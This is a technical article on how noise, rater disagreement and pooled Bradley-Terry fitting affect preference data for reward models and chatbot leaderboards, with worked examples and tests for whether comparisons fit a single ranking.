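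Suppose raters repeat their own choice 75% of the time and agree with each other 62.5% of the time, which gives kappas of 0.5 and 0.25. If slips, where a rater picks the answer they don't prefer, are equally likely on every comparison, dividing 0.25 by 0.5 removes their effect. The result, 0.5, is the kappa that raters would reach if they never slipped, and it corresponds to 75% agreement. So of the 37.5% of cases in which two raters disagree, about 25 points come from real differences and 12.5 are added by slips. On a typical pair of answers, about 85% of people really prefer one, 15% prefer the other, and everyone slips about 15% of the time. A predictor with no information about the rater can match at most 75% of single labels, but one that learned each person's tastes could match 85%.

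Raters who remember their earlier answers can produce the same gap without any real disagreement. If they would repeat their earlier choice 62.5% of the time when judging a pair afresh, but copy it from memory on a third of the pairs, repeat agreement rises to 75%.

Few studies of AI answers have published how often raters repeat their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use what they remember about a person, had ten participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Because of that difference, the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. But the two groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons,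 so the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points either way and could easily be chance.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured consistency within and between annotators, who rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When annotators rated pairs again after a delay, with the order reversed, they repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases. They also gave identical answers the top score in 46 of 48 checks, which suggests that they were paying attention. However, 24 repeats are too few to compare with a between-rater rate, because the confidence interval for the repeat rate runs from about 48% to 86%.

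*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed pairs of answers from each of two data sets to see what raters disagreed about. Raters as a group tend to favour longer answers, but individuals often differed on how much detail they wanted. They also differed on formatting, taste and whether an assistant should refuse a request. In some pairs, both answers were refusals that differed only in manner.

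Without repeat ratings, a statistical model can sometimes help separate noise from real disagreement. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about raters' backgrounds to discard careless labels while keeping differences between groups. On artificial data with known true labels, the method recovered those labels better than standard ways of combining votes. Because it relies on background information, it can miss real disagreement that does not follow the recorded groups.

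### Published agreement rates

In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers set the pattern for RLHF on general requests. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, criticise the Anthropic data for relying on crowd workers with limited quality control. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites early work in which raters agreed 73% of the time on answers to general instructions. It also cites 76% for summaries, though that figure measures people's agreement with labels already collected.

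Recent rates are not clearly higher. The table applies the two bounds from the previous calculations to each one.

| What raters compared | Source of the rate | Agreement between raters | Ceiling against one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to general instructions | *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* | 73% | 73–84% |
| Long research reports | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 71.4% | 71–83% |
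| Professional work products | *GDPval* | 71% | 71–82% |
| Emotional conversations | *AttuneBench* (2026) | 57.6% | 58–69% |

Some of the spread in agreement comes from differences in subject. For the research reports, kappa was 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts (raw agreement of about 75% and 67%). The AttuneBench figure comes from three raters, and one pair agreed 49.1% of the time, which is no better than chance. That pair also differed most in age, sex and mental health history, but one pair is too few to tell whether those differences caused the low agreement.

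Ties make agreement rates harder to compare. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, reports that two human annotators gave the same verdict only 44.0% of the time. They gave opposite verdicts in 10% of cases, and in the rest one of them called a tie. Two LLM judges gave the same verdict 82.0% of the time on the same kind of material. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, also allows ties and reports agreement near 80% among people and above 90% among LLM judges. Agreement between LLM judges is weak evidence of human preferences, since models trained on similar text can share the same biases.

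The most impressive published figure, a kappa of 0.89, needs the most care because Wang and colleagues calculated it after filtering out some of the disagreement. It comes from HelpSteer3, a collection of 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators, and uses a version of kappa that gives less weight to small differences on a six-point scale. Each sample had three to five annotations. The researchers kept the three that agreed most, then dropped samples on which even those three differed widely. If annotators had only two options, the first step would guarantee perfect agreement on any sample with five votes, because at least three would match. The effect on a six-point scale is smaller, but it still raises agreement. Wang and colleagues credit the filtering along with strict recruitment and quality control, but the published figure doesn't separate their effects.

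### Splitting a budget between items and raters

Collecting several votes on one pair leaves less money for other pairs. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, simulated this trade-off. The researchers fitted probability distributions to human labels for toxic comments, unsafe chatbot conversations, offensive text and tweets about jobs, then simulated ratings from them, along with answers from two machines. Machine A answered as the raters did and machine B was slightly distorted, so a sound evaluation should show that A is better. The researchers varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

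In every data set, at least one way of scoring the machines detected the difference with 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than ten raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents this as evidence that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few. The result depends heavily on the scoring method. When the simulator compared the spread of each machine's answers with the spread of the raters' answers, 500 to 1,000 ratings were enough on the toxicity, safety and offensiveness data, with 80 to 140 raters per item. That leaves only six to eight items, which could hardly represent the variety of requests people send to a chatbot.

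Accuracy against the majority vote, by contrast, worked best with one or two raters per item, and needed 1,000 to 2,500 ratings on the same three data sets. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, the better machine scored higher in 86% of runs with one rater on each item, but in only 41% with 100 raters on each of 25 items. Most tests of reward models use accuracy of this kind. The researchers did not check their results on newly collected data because, they say, it would have exceeded their budget, and none of the data sets consists of comparisons between answers.

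A follow-up by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, casts doubt on the figure of 1,000. They resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. The toxicity raters had each rated comments in batches of 20, so one harsh rater affected 20 items at once. When the simulation accounted for the batches, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight scores. On the safety data, majority accuracy needed 5,000 ratings, compared with 1,000 in the first study. Preference collectors often ask each rater for hundreds of judgments, so they should expect a similar increase and store an anonymous identifier with every vote.

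Spreading votes over many prompts also makes a leaderboard more precise. Suppose model A wins 85% of votes on half the prompts and 35% on the other half, or 60% overall. One vote on each of 1,000 prompts gives that average a standard error of 1.5 points. Ten votes on each of 100 prompts cost the same but give a standard error of 2.8 points, because the result depends more on which prompts the collector chose. Single votes can't be used to measure agreement, though, so a collector can put most of the budget into single votes on different prompts and have ten raters judge each of about 100 randomly chosen pairs. That is enough to estimate the noise ceiling and how many pairs divide people evenly.

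## What a pooled ranking shows when people want different things

More votes make a pooled ranking more precise, but they do not make clear what the order means when voters want different things. Suppose that, on a benefit scale from 0 to 1, model A gives 60% of users 0.2 more than model B does and gives the other 40% 0.8 less. Average benefit is then higher with B, by 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.20.

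Let each user vote by the Bradley-Terry model, but with personal scores:

P(user chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (benefit of A − benefit of B)))

The number β sets how closely choices follow benefits. At β = 0 everyone chooses at random, and at a very large β everyone picks the model that is better for them. At β = 10, the larger group chooses A 88.1% of the time and the smaller group 0.03% of the time. A therefore wins 52.9% of the votes, a lead of about 20 Elo points. About 1,200 votes would typically rule out a tie, and further votes would tend to add confidence in the ranking that is worse for the average user.

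If everyone were perfectly consistent, A would win 60% of the votes. Either way, the vote share measures the average probability of choosing A, which barely changes when an already strong preference gets stronger. A loss of 0.3 already cuts a user's chance of choosing A to 5%, so a loss of 0.8 reduces A's vote share only slightly more. A population in which everyone gained 0.011 from A would also give it 52.9%. With one anonymous vote per person, nobody could distinguish the two populations, although they call for opposite rankings.

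### The pooled fit follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their Borda counts if every pair is compared equally often and the data are unlimited. An item's Borda count is the average probability that a rater chooses it over another item. The best-fitting scores predict exactly as many wins for each item as it had, so an item with more wins gets a higher score.

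In elections, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter places below it. A consistent rater likewise adds to an item's score according to how many items they place below it, regardless of how far below. The resulting order matches the order of average benefit if people's differences from the average are distributed the same way for every item. The two orders can differ when some items divide people more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on users' votes removes information that a poorer minority badly needs.

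With three or more items, the order can also depend on how often each item appears. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, whose choices follow the formula above with β = 1 on a wider scale of benefit.

| Answer | Benefit to type 1 | Benefit to type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
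| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second answer has the highest average and wins a majority against each of the others, with 50.2% against the first and 52.0% against the third. But the first answer wins 57.5% against the third, so comparisons with the third raise its score more. If the third answer makes up 2% of the answers drawn for comparison, the pooled fit ranks the second answer on top. At 4%, it ranks the first answer on top. Unlimited votes would not change this. Someone can test a real ranking for this problem by refitting the scores with the pairs reweighted, for example so that every pair counts equally. If the leaders swap places by more than sampling noise would explain, the order depends partly on how often each pair was compared.

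Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. They estimated scores for the four possible replies among Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party. The third reply had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third choice of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average score. A modest change in how often each reply was drawn for comparison changed which one had the highest Borda count. The scores depend on an assumed link between benefit and choice, so the average is also an estimate.

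Pooling can also mix choices made under different instructions. In the Anthropic collection of helpful and harmless answers, some raters picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

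They then trained reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, differences between answers explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% on the helpful part and 77% on the harmless part. A low figure is a useful sign that raters may be applying different standards, but it can't confirm this, because raters' random mistakes also widen the ranges.

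### How much average benefit pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the loss can get. They define distortion as the average benefit of the best item divided by the average benefit of the item that a method selects, in the least favourable population and with unlimited votes. If each person gives one comparison and there are many items, no method can guarantee a distortion below

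(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This bound is 1.08 at β = 1 and 5.0 at β = 10. The pooled Bradley-Terry fit has a weaker guarantee, which is higher than this bound but at most its square, or 25 at β = 10.

The proof relies on a population in which every pair of items splits evenly. Suppose β = 10 and 4.8% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special item and nothing from the rest, while everyone else gets 0.01 from each ordinary item and nothing from the special one. The special item's average benefit is five times that of any other, yet every comparison comes out at 50%, so a method can only guess which item is special.

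These are worst cases, and a real population may lose far less. The bounds matter more for raters whose choices follow their benefits closely, because those choices reveal less about how strongly the raters feel. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena used the same pooled fit and showed new and highly ranked models more often than others. In their theory, the loss has no upper limit if the sampling favours particular pairs of models.

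A voting rule called maximal lotteries reaches the 5.0 bound. It assigns each item a probability so that an item drawn at random with those probabilities wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any rival. This makes the rule more useful for deciding how often a model should give each answer than for publishing a ranking.

### Hidden groups of raters

Anonymous comparisons often don't contain enough information to find the groups in the data and score the items separately for each. *MoPLEx* (2026), a study of how to estimate preferences for several groups at once, gives an example with four answers. In one population, half of the people rank them A, B, C, D, and the other half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C, and the other half B, A, C, D. In both populations, A and B split evenly, C and D split evenly, and everyone puts A and B above C and D. The pairwise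 results are therefore identical, and so are the rankings of any three answers.

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several items. *MoPLEx* states that under this model, nobody can in general recover k groups if each person ranks 2k − 1 items or fewer. Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four items, and *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proved that four are enough. In a simulation with comparisons of two items, *MoPLEx* recovered three or four groups no better than random guessing. The 2k − 1 limit concerns recovering every possible set of groups, so some cases may be easier. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) showed that for two groups and at least four items, only a vanishingly small set of cases has a second explanation that fits the rankings equally well. Groups may still be so similar that separating them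 takes an impractical amount of data.

Linking each rater's votes removes the ambiguity in the four-answer example. If the same people compare A with B and C with D, those who choose A also choose C in one population and D in the other. Data collectors can check this by storing an anonymous rater identifier with each vote.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, examine what disagreement on a single pair can reveal. If A wins 70% of the votes, everyone may lean toward A to the same degree, people may be firmly split, or 40% may always choose A while the other 60% have no preference and click at random. In the first case, the random noise can be averaged out. A stable split might justify different answers for different people, and a lack of preference suggests that the question needs rewording.

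Two changes to the rating task separate these cases. Showing the same raters the pair again reveals a stable split, because raters then agree with their own earlier choices more often than with each other. A "no preference" button measures the remaining share directly. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues found that a rule for choosing among the three responses did little better than chance on anonymous votes, and was reliable only when it had both the repeat ratings and the "no preference" data. They did not test it on human raters, who might use the button to save effort.

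### Asking the same person about the same pair

Repeated answers can also show how strongly someone prefers a model, if people waver more between models they value similarly. If a person chooses A in 88% of repetitions and β is 10, the formula implies that A is worth 0.2 more to that person than the alternative. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculated how many repetitions are needed to rank models correctly by average benefit.

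In their setup, the researchers draw a random user and one of that user's tasks, then ask the user to compare the same two models on the task d times. Each model has a benefit between 0 and 1 for each user and task, and benefits may differ between users in any way. The answers independently follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known β. The problem's difficulty depends on Δ, the smallest gap in average benefit between any two models.

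The obvious method estimates each user's gap from their share of wins, limits the estimate to the possible range of −1 to 1, and averages over users. Limiting the estimates biases the average. If a user's true gap is 1, estimates that are too high are cut to 1 while those that are too low remain, so the average falls short. The shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√d, and recruiting more users doesn't reduce it. This method needs on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions per user and task, so halving the gap Δ quadruples the number.

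Aiyer and Shao correct the bias in several ways. One replaces the logarithm in the usual estimate, log(wins/losses)/β, with a difference of harmonic numbers. The harmonic number of w is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w, or 0 when w is zero. A user who chooses A in three of four repetitions then scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) − 1 = 0.83 before the division by β. If A wins all four, the logarithm is infinite, but the harmonic version gives 2.08. The remaining bias shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the number of repetitions needed rises only with log(1/Δ).

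A different correction keeps the limited estimates but uses a precomputed table to replace each possible value. It also needs on the order of log(1/Δ) repetitions, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in general. Their proof builds two populations with opposite average orders whose answers look identical unless each user gives enough repetitions.

Their randomised method reduces the average effort further. The logarithm of the odds equals an infinite sum, whose kth term is the chance that A wins k times in a row minus the chance that B does, all divided by k. One user's answers are enough to estimate each term directly. The method draws a random stopping point for each user. For every k up to that point, it adds 1/k if A has won all of the first k answers and subtracts 1/k if B has. Later terms get more weight to make up for the users who stopped earlier. For example, if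 half of the users get a second question, the second term counts double. The maximum number of questions still grows with log(1/Δ), but the average stays constant however small Δ becomes.

The table shows how many repetitions each method needed in a simulation with five models, β = 1 and strongly divided users, assuming an unlimited supply of users. Of the two closest models, about a third of users strongly preferred one and the rest mildly preferred the other.

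| Smallest gap Δ | Plain averaging | Harmonic correction | Lookup table | Random stopping (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 12 | 1.8 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 16 | 2.1 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 16 | 2.2 |

Single answers were enough at a gap of 0.02, even with this much disagreement. At a gap of 0.015, they were enough until at least 80% of the contexts were divisive. The lookup table requires at least 12 repetitions even in easy cases because the bias has to stay small for every possible user.

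Aiyer and Shao also built a simulation from real Chatbot Arena votes. They sorted the prompts into 30 groups by topic, fitted separate Bradley-Terry scores in each, and selected five models, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the actual mix of prompts, one answer per user and task was enough to rank the models correctly. Plain averaging failed only when the researchers changed the mix to make it fail. It then needed 96 repetitions to get the order right, while the harmonic correction needed four. This is mildly reassuring about differences between tasks. But the researchers set the models' average benefits themselves, and each topic's scores already pool many people, so the test can't show whether the real leaderboard ranks models correctly for its users.

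Setting β = 1 also makes the problem easier. At that value no user chooses either model more than 73% of the time, so repeat agreement cannot exceed 61%, whereas the ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices 68% of the time. More consistent raters need more repetitions, because repeating a question reveals less about how strongly they feel, and nothing if they never change their answer. In the opening example with β = 10, the harmonic correction puts B ahead only from the eighth repetition, and after 20 it still estimates B's advantage as 0.025 instead of 0.20.

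The amount of data required is another obstacle. With 32 repetitions and the altered mix of prompts, the harmonic correction found the full order in 60% of simulations with 100,000 combinations of user and task, and in nearly all of them with a million, which takes 32 million comparisons. By contrast, Chatbot Arena's data from January 2024 held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and users rarely if ever judged the same question twice. Raters who answered repeated questions from memory would also make a mild preference look strong.

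It may be easier to ask people directly how strong their preference is, with a slider or with options such as "slightly better" and "much better". In the theory of Siththaranjan and colleagues, ratings of benefit average out correctly. In practice, people use scales differently, so their ratings also need checking for consistency.

### Fitting the majority's choices

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) recovers the average order from single votes by assuming that people's preferences vary symmetrically around the average, so that equal departures in opposite directions are equally common. Under this assumption, the majority on each pair prefers the item with the higher average benefit. The estimator therefore chooses scores whose order agrees with as many individual votes as possible, rather than scores that reproduce the win rates.

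The two fits differ because the usual one gives some people more weight than others. Aouad and colleagues show that when the answers' measured features follow a bell curve, the pooled fit weights each person by how uncertain their choices are, so people with firm views count for less. In the table of three answers above, the sign estimator would rank the second answer on top however often the third appeared, because the second wins both of its majority votes.

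The sign estimator would also put A first in the opening example, where a majority with mild preferences outvotes a minority with much more at stake. Those preferences are not symmetric. A collector who sees only single votes can't check the symmetry assumption, but can consider whether some answers might be slightly convenient for most people and harmful to a few.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method with 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 interview questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied the probability that each simulated person would choose each answer in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. After 200,000 simulated votes, the usual fit disagreed with the average preference on roughly 13% of pairs, and the sign estimator disagreed on less than 8%. The angle between the estimated and true scoring directions was 63° with the usual fit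 and 41° with the sign estimator, where 0° is a perfect estimate and 90° is an unrelated one.

For comparison, they also sorted the personas into groups using the identity behind each vote. Using two groups improved on the usual fit, but using three or five did worse than two. The sign estimator beat them all without knowing who had voted. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, which suggests that the method tolerates some departure from it. But their preferences were fairly similar, differing by ten percentage points on average, and real people may disagree more than a language model's simulations of them. Halving the guaranteed limit on the method's error takes about eight times as many votes.

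### Whether average benefit is the right target

All of these corrections assume that a ranking should measure average benefit. Aouad and colleagues justify this assumption with a theorem in which the economist John Harsanyi derived the sum of individual benefits as the measure of social welfare. Shirali and colleagues add that choices determine each person's scores only up to an added constant. A rule such as "pick the answer that is best for the worst-off group" can therefore give a different result when one group's constant changes, even though nobody's choices have changed. Weighted averages avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice among them.

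Averaging people's benefits also requires a common unit, which their choices do not provide. The calculations above assume the same β for everyone, so they treat a person who chooses consistently as having more to gain. That person may just be more attentive or know the subject better, while a careless rater with a great deal at stake would look almost indifferent. If β varies between people, the estimated average changes, and no amount of choice data alone can separate a person's β from the size of their benefits.

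Someone who rejects comparing how strongly different people prefer things can reasonably favor one person, one vote. On this view, A deserves its 52.9% in the opening example, and B's 0.20 advantage comes from the assumed scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging self-reported strength would give raters a reason to exaggerate, though the Borda count can also reward misreporting. Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether average benefit is the right standard. But a majority order leaves the students who need the Pell Grant with a worse chatbot, and many people would find a similar result hard to defend for medical or financial advice.

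A pooled Bradley-Terry ranking can differ from the majority's preferences, so choosing the majority as the target does not by itself justify using one. The two agree when there are only two items, but in the table of three answers the pooled fit can rank the first answer on top even though most votes favour the second over it. A majority order is better found by counting the votes for each pair separately or by using the sign estimator, which needs no symmetry assumption for this purpose. Pairwise majorities may also form a cycle, in which case no order satisfies all of them.

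## Testing whether the data fit a single ranking

Bradley-Terry scores produce an order even when the comparisons do not support one. Two tests can reveal this. The coin-flip test checks whether the results differ from what random choices would produce. The goodness-of-fit test checks whether one score per item can reproduce the win rates. Suppose raters compare three models, 100 times for each pair. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and C beats A 55 times, so no single order agrees with all three majorities.

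### The coin-flip test

If every rater clicked at random, each model would win about 50 of its 100 comparisons with each rival. If one model wins w of a pair's n votes, the coin-flip test statistic for that pair is (w − n/2)² / (n/4), the squared distance from an even split divided by the variance of w under random clicking. The three pairs give 4, 4 and 1, which sum to 9. Under random clicking, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one per pair, and would reach 9 only about 3% of the time. Raters therefore seem to favour one model in at least some of the pairs.

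A small sum is weaker evidence. If the true win rate were 55% in every pair, 100 votes per pair would give a significant result only about one time in four. Votes from two equal groups of raters with firm, opposite views would also look like coin flips. The test is usually too easy on a public leaderboard, because the best models beat the worst by wide margins. It is more useful for a few closely ranked models whose order is in doubt.

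### The goodness-of-fit test

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of each result are the difference between two scores. These differences cancel around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, so the log-odds must sum to zero. In the data, they are ln(60/40) = 0.405 for A over B, the same for B over C, and ln(55/45) = 0.201 for C over A, and they sum to 1.01. Each has a variance of 1/(n·p·(1 − p)), and the three variances add up to 0.124, so the standard error of the sum is 0.35. The sum is 2.9 standard errors from zero. If the model held, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time.

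The fit still produces scores. A has 105 wins out of 200, B has 100 and C has 95, so A ranks first, 23 Elo points ahead of C. The table compares the observed wins with the wins these scores predict.

| Pair | Observed wins | Coin-flip sum | Wins predicted by the scores | Misfit sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 4 | 51.7 | 2.8 |
| B over C | 60 | 4 | 51.7 | 2.8 |
| A over C | 45 | 1 | 53.3 | 2.8 |
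| Total | | 9 | | 8.3 |

The scores predict that A beats C 53% of the time, although C won most of those comparisons. The misfit sum is calculated like the coin-flip sum, but with each distance measured from the predicted number of wins. It works for any number of items. Its degrees of freedom are the number of compared pairs minus the number of items, plus one, which gives 1 for the triangle and 36 for ten models that have all been compared with one another.

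The misfit accounts for 8.3 of the coin-flip total of 9. The scores explain only the other 0.7, and random clicking would produce at least that much 72% of the time. Raters did have preferences here, but almost none of the evidence supports the order A, B, C. The coin-flip test alone would not show this.

Data can also fail to fit one scale without forming a cycle. Suppose A had beaten C 55 times instead of 45. The majorities would then agree on the order A, B, C, but A's and C's results against B imply that A should beat C 69% of the time. With 100 votes per pair, the gap between 55% and 69% is 1.7 standard errors, and with 300 it would be 3.0. This kind of misfit distorts the predicted win rates more than the order. With very many votes, the test also detects misfits too small to matter, so a significant result doesn't show that the misfit is large. At 10,000 votes per pair, the test would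 flag a cycle in which each model beats the next 50.6% of the time.

### Cycles from consistent raters

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a group can have cyclic preferences even when none of its members does. Suppose one rater ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

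The worked example could have arisen in the same way, from 100 raters who each judge every pair once and never contradict themselves. If 45 of them rank the models A > B > C, 25 rank them C > B > A, 15 rank them B > C > A and 15 rank them C > A > B, then 60 prefer A to B, 60 prefer B to C and 45 prefer A to C, exactly as in the example. More careful raters would not remove this cycle, because it comes from differences between the raters' preferences.

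A rater with a consistent order can hold at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. If all raters are consistent, the three win rates therefore cannot average more than two thirds. If each model beat the next 70% of the time, some raters must have contradicted themselves. In the example the average is 58%, so the totals alone don't show whether any raters did.

Recording who cast each vote helps separate inconsistent raters from consistent raters who disagree, because the cycles within each person's own choices can be counted. Someone who clicks at random produces a cycle in a quarter of triangles, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cyclic. Rater identity also affects the test itself, which assumes independent votes. If the same 100 consistent people judged all three pairs, the standard error of the log-odds sum would be about 0.2 instead of 0.35, and the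 evidence against a single scale would be stronger than calculated.

### Which data one scale can describe

Pukdee and colleagues ask when a set of comparisons can fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Their condition is the Bradley-Terry formula written as odds. Each answer to a prompt must have one positive number, and the odds that one answer is preferred to another must equal the ratio of their numbers.

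They also describe how drawing the chosen and rejected answers independently guarantees that the data fit a single ranking. Suppose chosen answers are A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and rejected answers are A 20%, B 30% and C 50%. The odds of A over B are then (0.5 × 0.3) to (0.3 × 0.2), or 2.5 to 1. B beats C at the same odds, and A beats C at 6.25 to 1, which is 2.5 squared. Each answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its share among chosen answers to its share among rejected ones. A developer who takes good answers from one source and bad answers from another, without matching them, meets this condition automatically.

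Making one answer by editing the other violates the independence condition. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model may be wrong for the data. It happens in the *RightDiff* pool, where working programs are paired with deliberately broken copies. This is only a warning, because if each program appears in a single pair with its own broken copy, some set of scores will always fit. Problems can arise once a reward model has to score all the programs from shared features. The condition is also not easy to test directly. Standard tests exist for simple data, but Pukdee and colleagues expect them to be difficult to apply to text.

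When no single scale fits the data, the usual training method returns the closest Bradley-Terry model, which minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true win probability and the model's, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often raters compared each pair. The divergence measures how much worse the model's probability predicts votes than the true probability does.

As in the earlier example with two types of user, these weights can determine the order. If raters compared A with C 1,000 times at the same win rate, the order of the three models would become C, B, A. When a single scale fits the data, uneven counts affect only the precision of the scores.

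Pukdee and colleagues confirmed this behaviour on artificial data with 16 items. They took preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and altered them so that no scale fitted, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both versions. The average error in predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered data. There, more comparisons gave a better estimate of the closest model, but that model was still wrong about individual pairs.

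### Margin and connectivity

Even when a single scale fits the data, two properties of the data determine how well that scale can be learned. One is the margin, the difference between two answers' true scores. If the error in the estimated score difference is smaller than the margin, the two answers are ranked in the right order, so pairs with larger margins tolerate more error.

Connectivity measures how well the comparisons link the items being ranked. Suppose raters have compared ten models thoroughly within two groups of five, but only one pair, with 20 votes, links the groups. Every estimated gap between models in different groups then depends on those 20 votes, which alone contribute a standard error of about 78 Elo points, however many votes each group has internally.

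*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, notes that the Arena's score does not require every pair of models to be compared, only that a chain of comparisons connects them all, because the Bradley-Terry model fills the gaps by assuming transitivity. The leaderboard therefore relies most on a single scale when ranking models that have never been compared directly, and the data cannot test its predictions for those pairs.

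In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues varied how good the rejected answers were. Connectivity was poor when the rejected answers were nearly always terrible or nearly always excellent. Poor connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but good connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to improve connectivity helped only when margins were large, since no arrangement of pairs made up for answers that were too similar.

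They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests.

| Training data | Content | Average margin | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | Reddit replies | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
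| UltraFeedback | General requests | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-related sets despite smaller margins, which fits the theory. But the comparison covers only four data sets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data. The test labels came from another reward model, so the accuracy column measures agreement with that model, not with people.

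### Formal tests for many items

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, worked out how small a departure from the model a test can detect. Their test uses a random walk over the items. Each step selects a random opponent of the current item and moves to it with the probability that it beats the current item. Over time, the walk spends more steps on stronger items. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, each item's long-run share of the steps is proportional to exp(score), and the walk moves between any two items equally often in each direction.

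In the example, the walker spends 35.7% of its time on A, 33.0% on B and 31.3% on C. These shares imply that A beats C 53% of the time, close to the usual fit. But in 1,000 steps the walker moves from A to C about 98 times and back only 70 times. Moves from C to B also outnumber the reverse by 28, as do moves from B to A, so on balance the walker circulates from A to C to B and back to A.

The test adds up the squared imbalances over all pairs. Random variation alone would make every square positive, so the formula corrects for it. The correction needs at least two votes on a pair, so the test skips pairs with only one.

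With n items and k votes per pair, the smallest average departure the test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Makur and Singh prove that no test can improve on this rate when every pair has been compared. The limit is therefore similar for 10 models with 100 votes per pair and for 100 models with 10 votes per pair, although the second case needs 11 times as many votes in total. The guarantees assume that votes are independent, no pair is extremely lopsided, and the comparisons link the items well.

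Even departures near this limit can affect a ranking. Makur and Singh construct cases in which a misfit that shrinks as 1/√n causes two close items to rank in one order by time share and the opposite order by average win rate. With only a few votes per pair, a collector might miss a misfit large enough to swap neighbouring items.

The theoretical cut-off for significance depends on unknown constants, so they propose two practical ways to set it. The first simulates many data sets from Bradley-Terry models with the same number of votes on each pair, calculates the statistic for each, and takes the value that only 5% exceed. The second reshuffles the real votes. It finds a loop, such as one vote each for A over B, B over C and C over A, and reverses all three votes. Each item still has one win and one loss from those votes, so its total number of wins does not change. Repeating this many times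 shows how much circulation would arise by chance among items with the same win totals.

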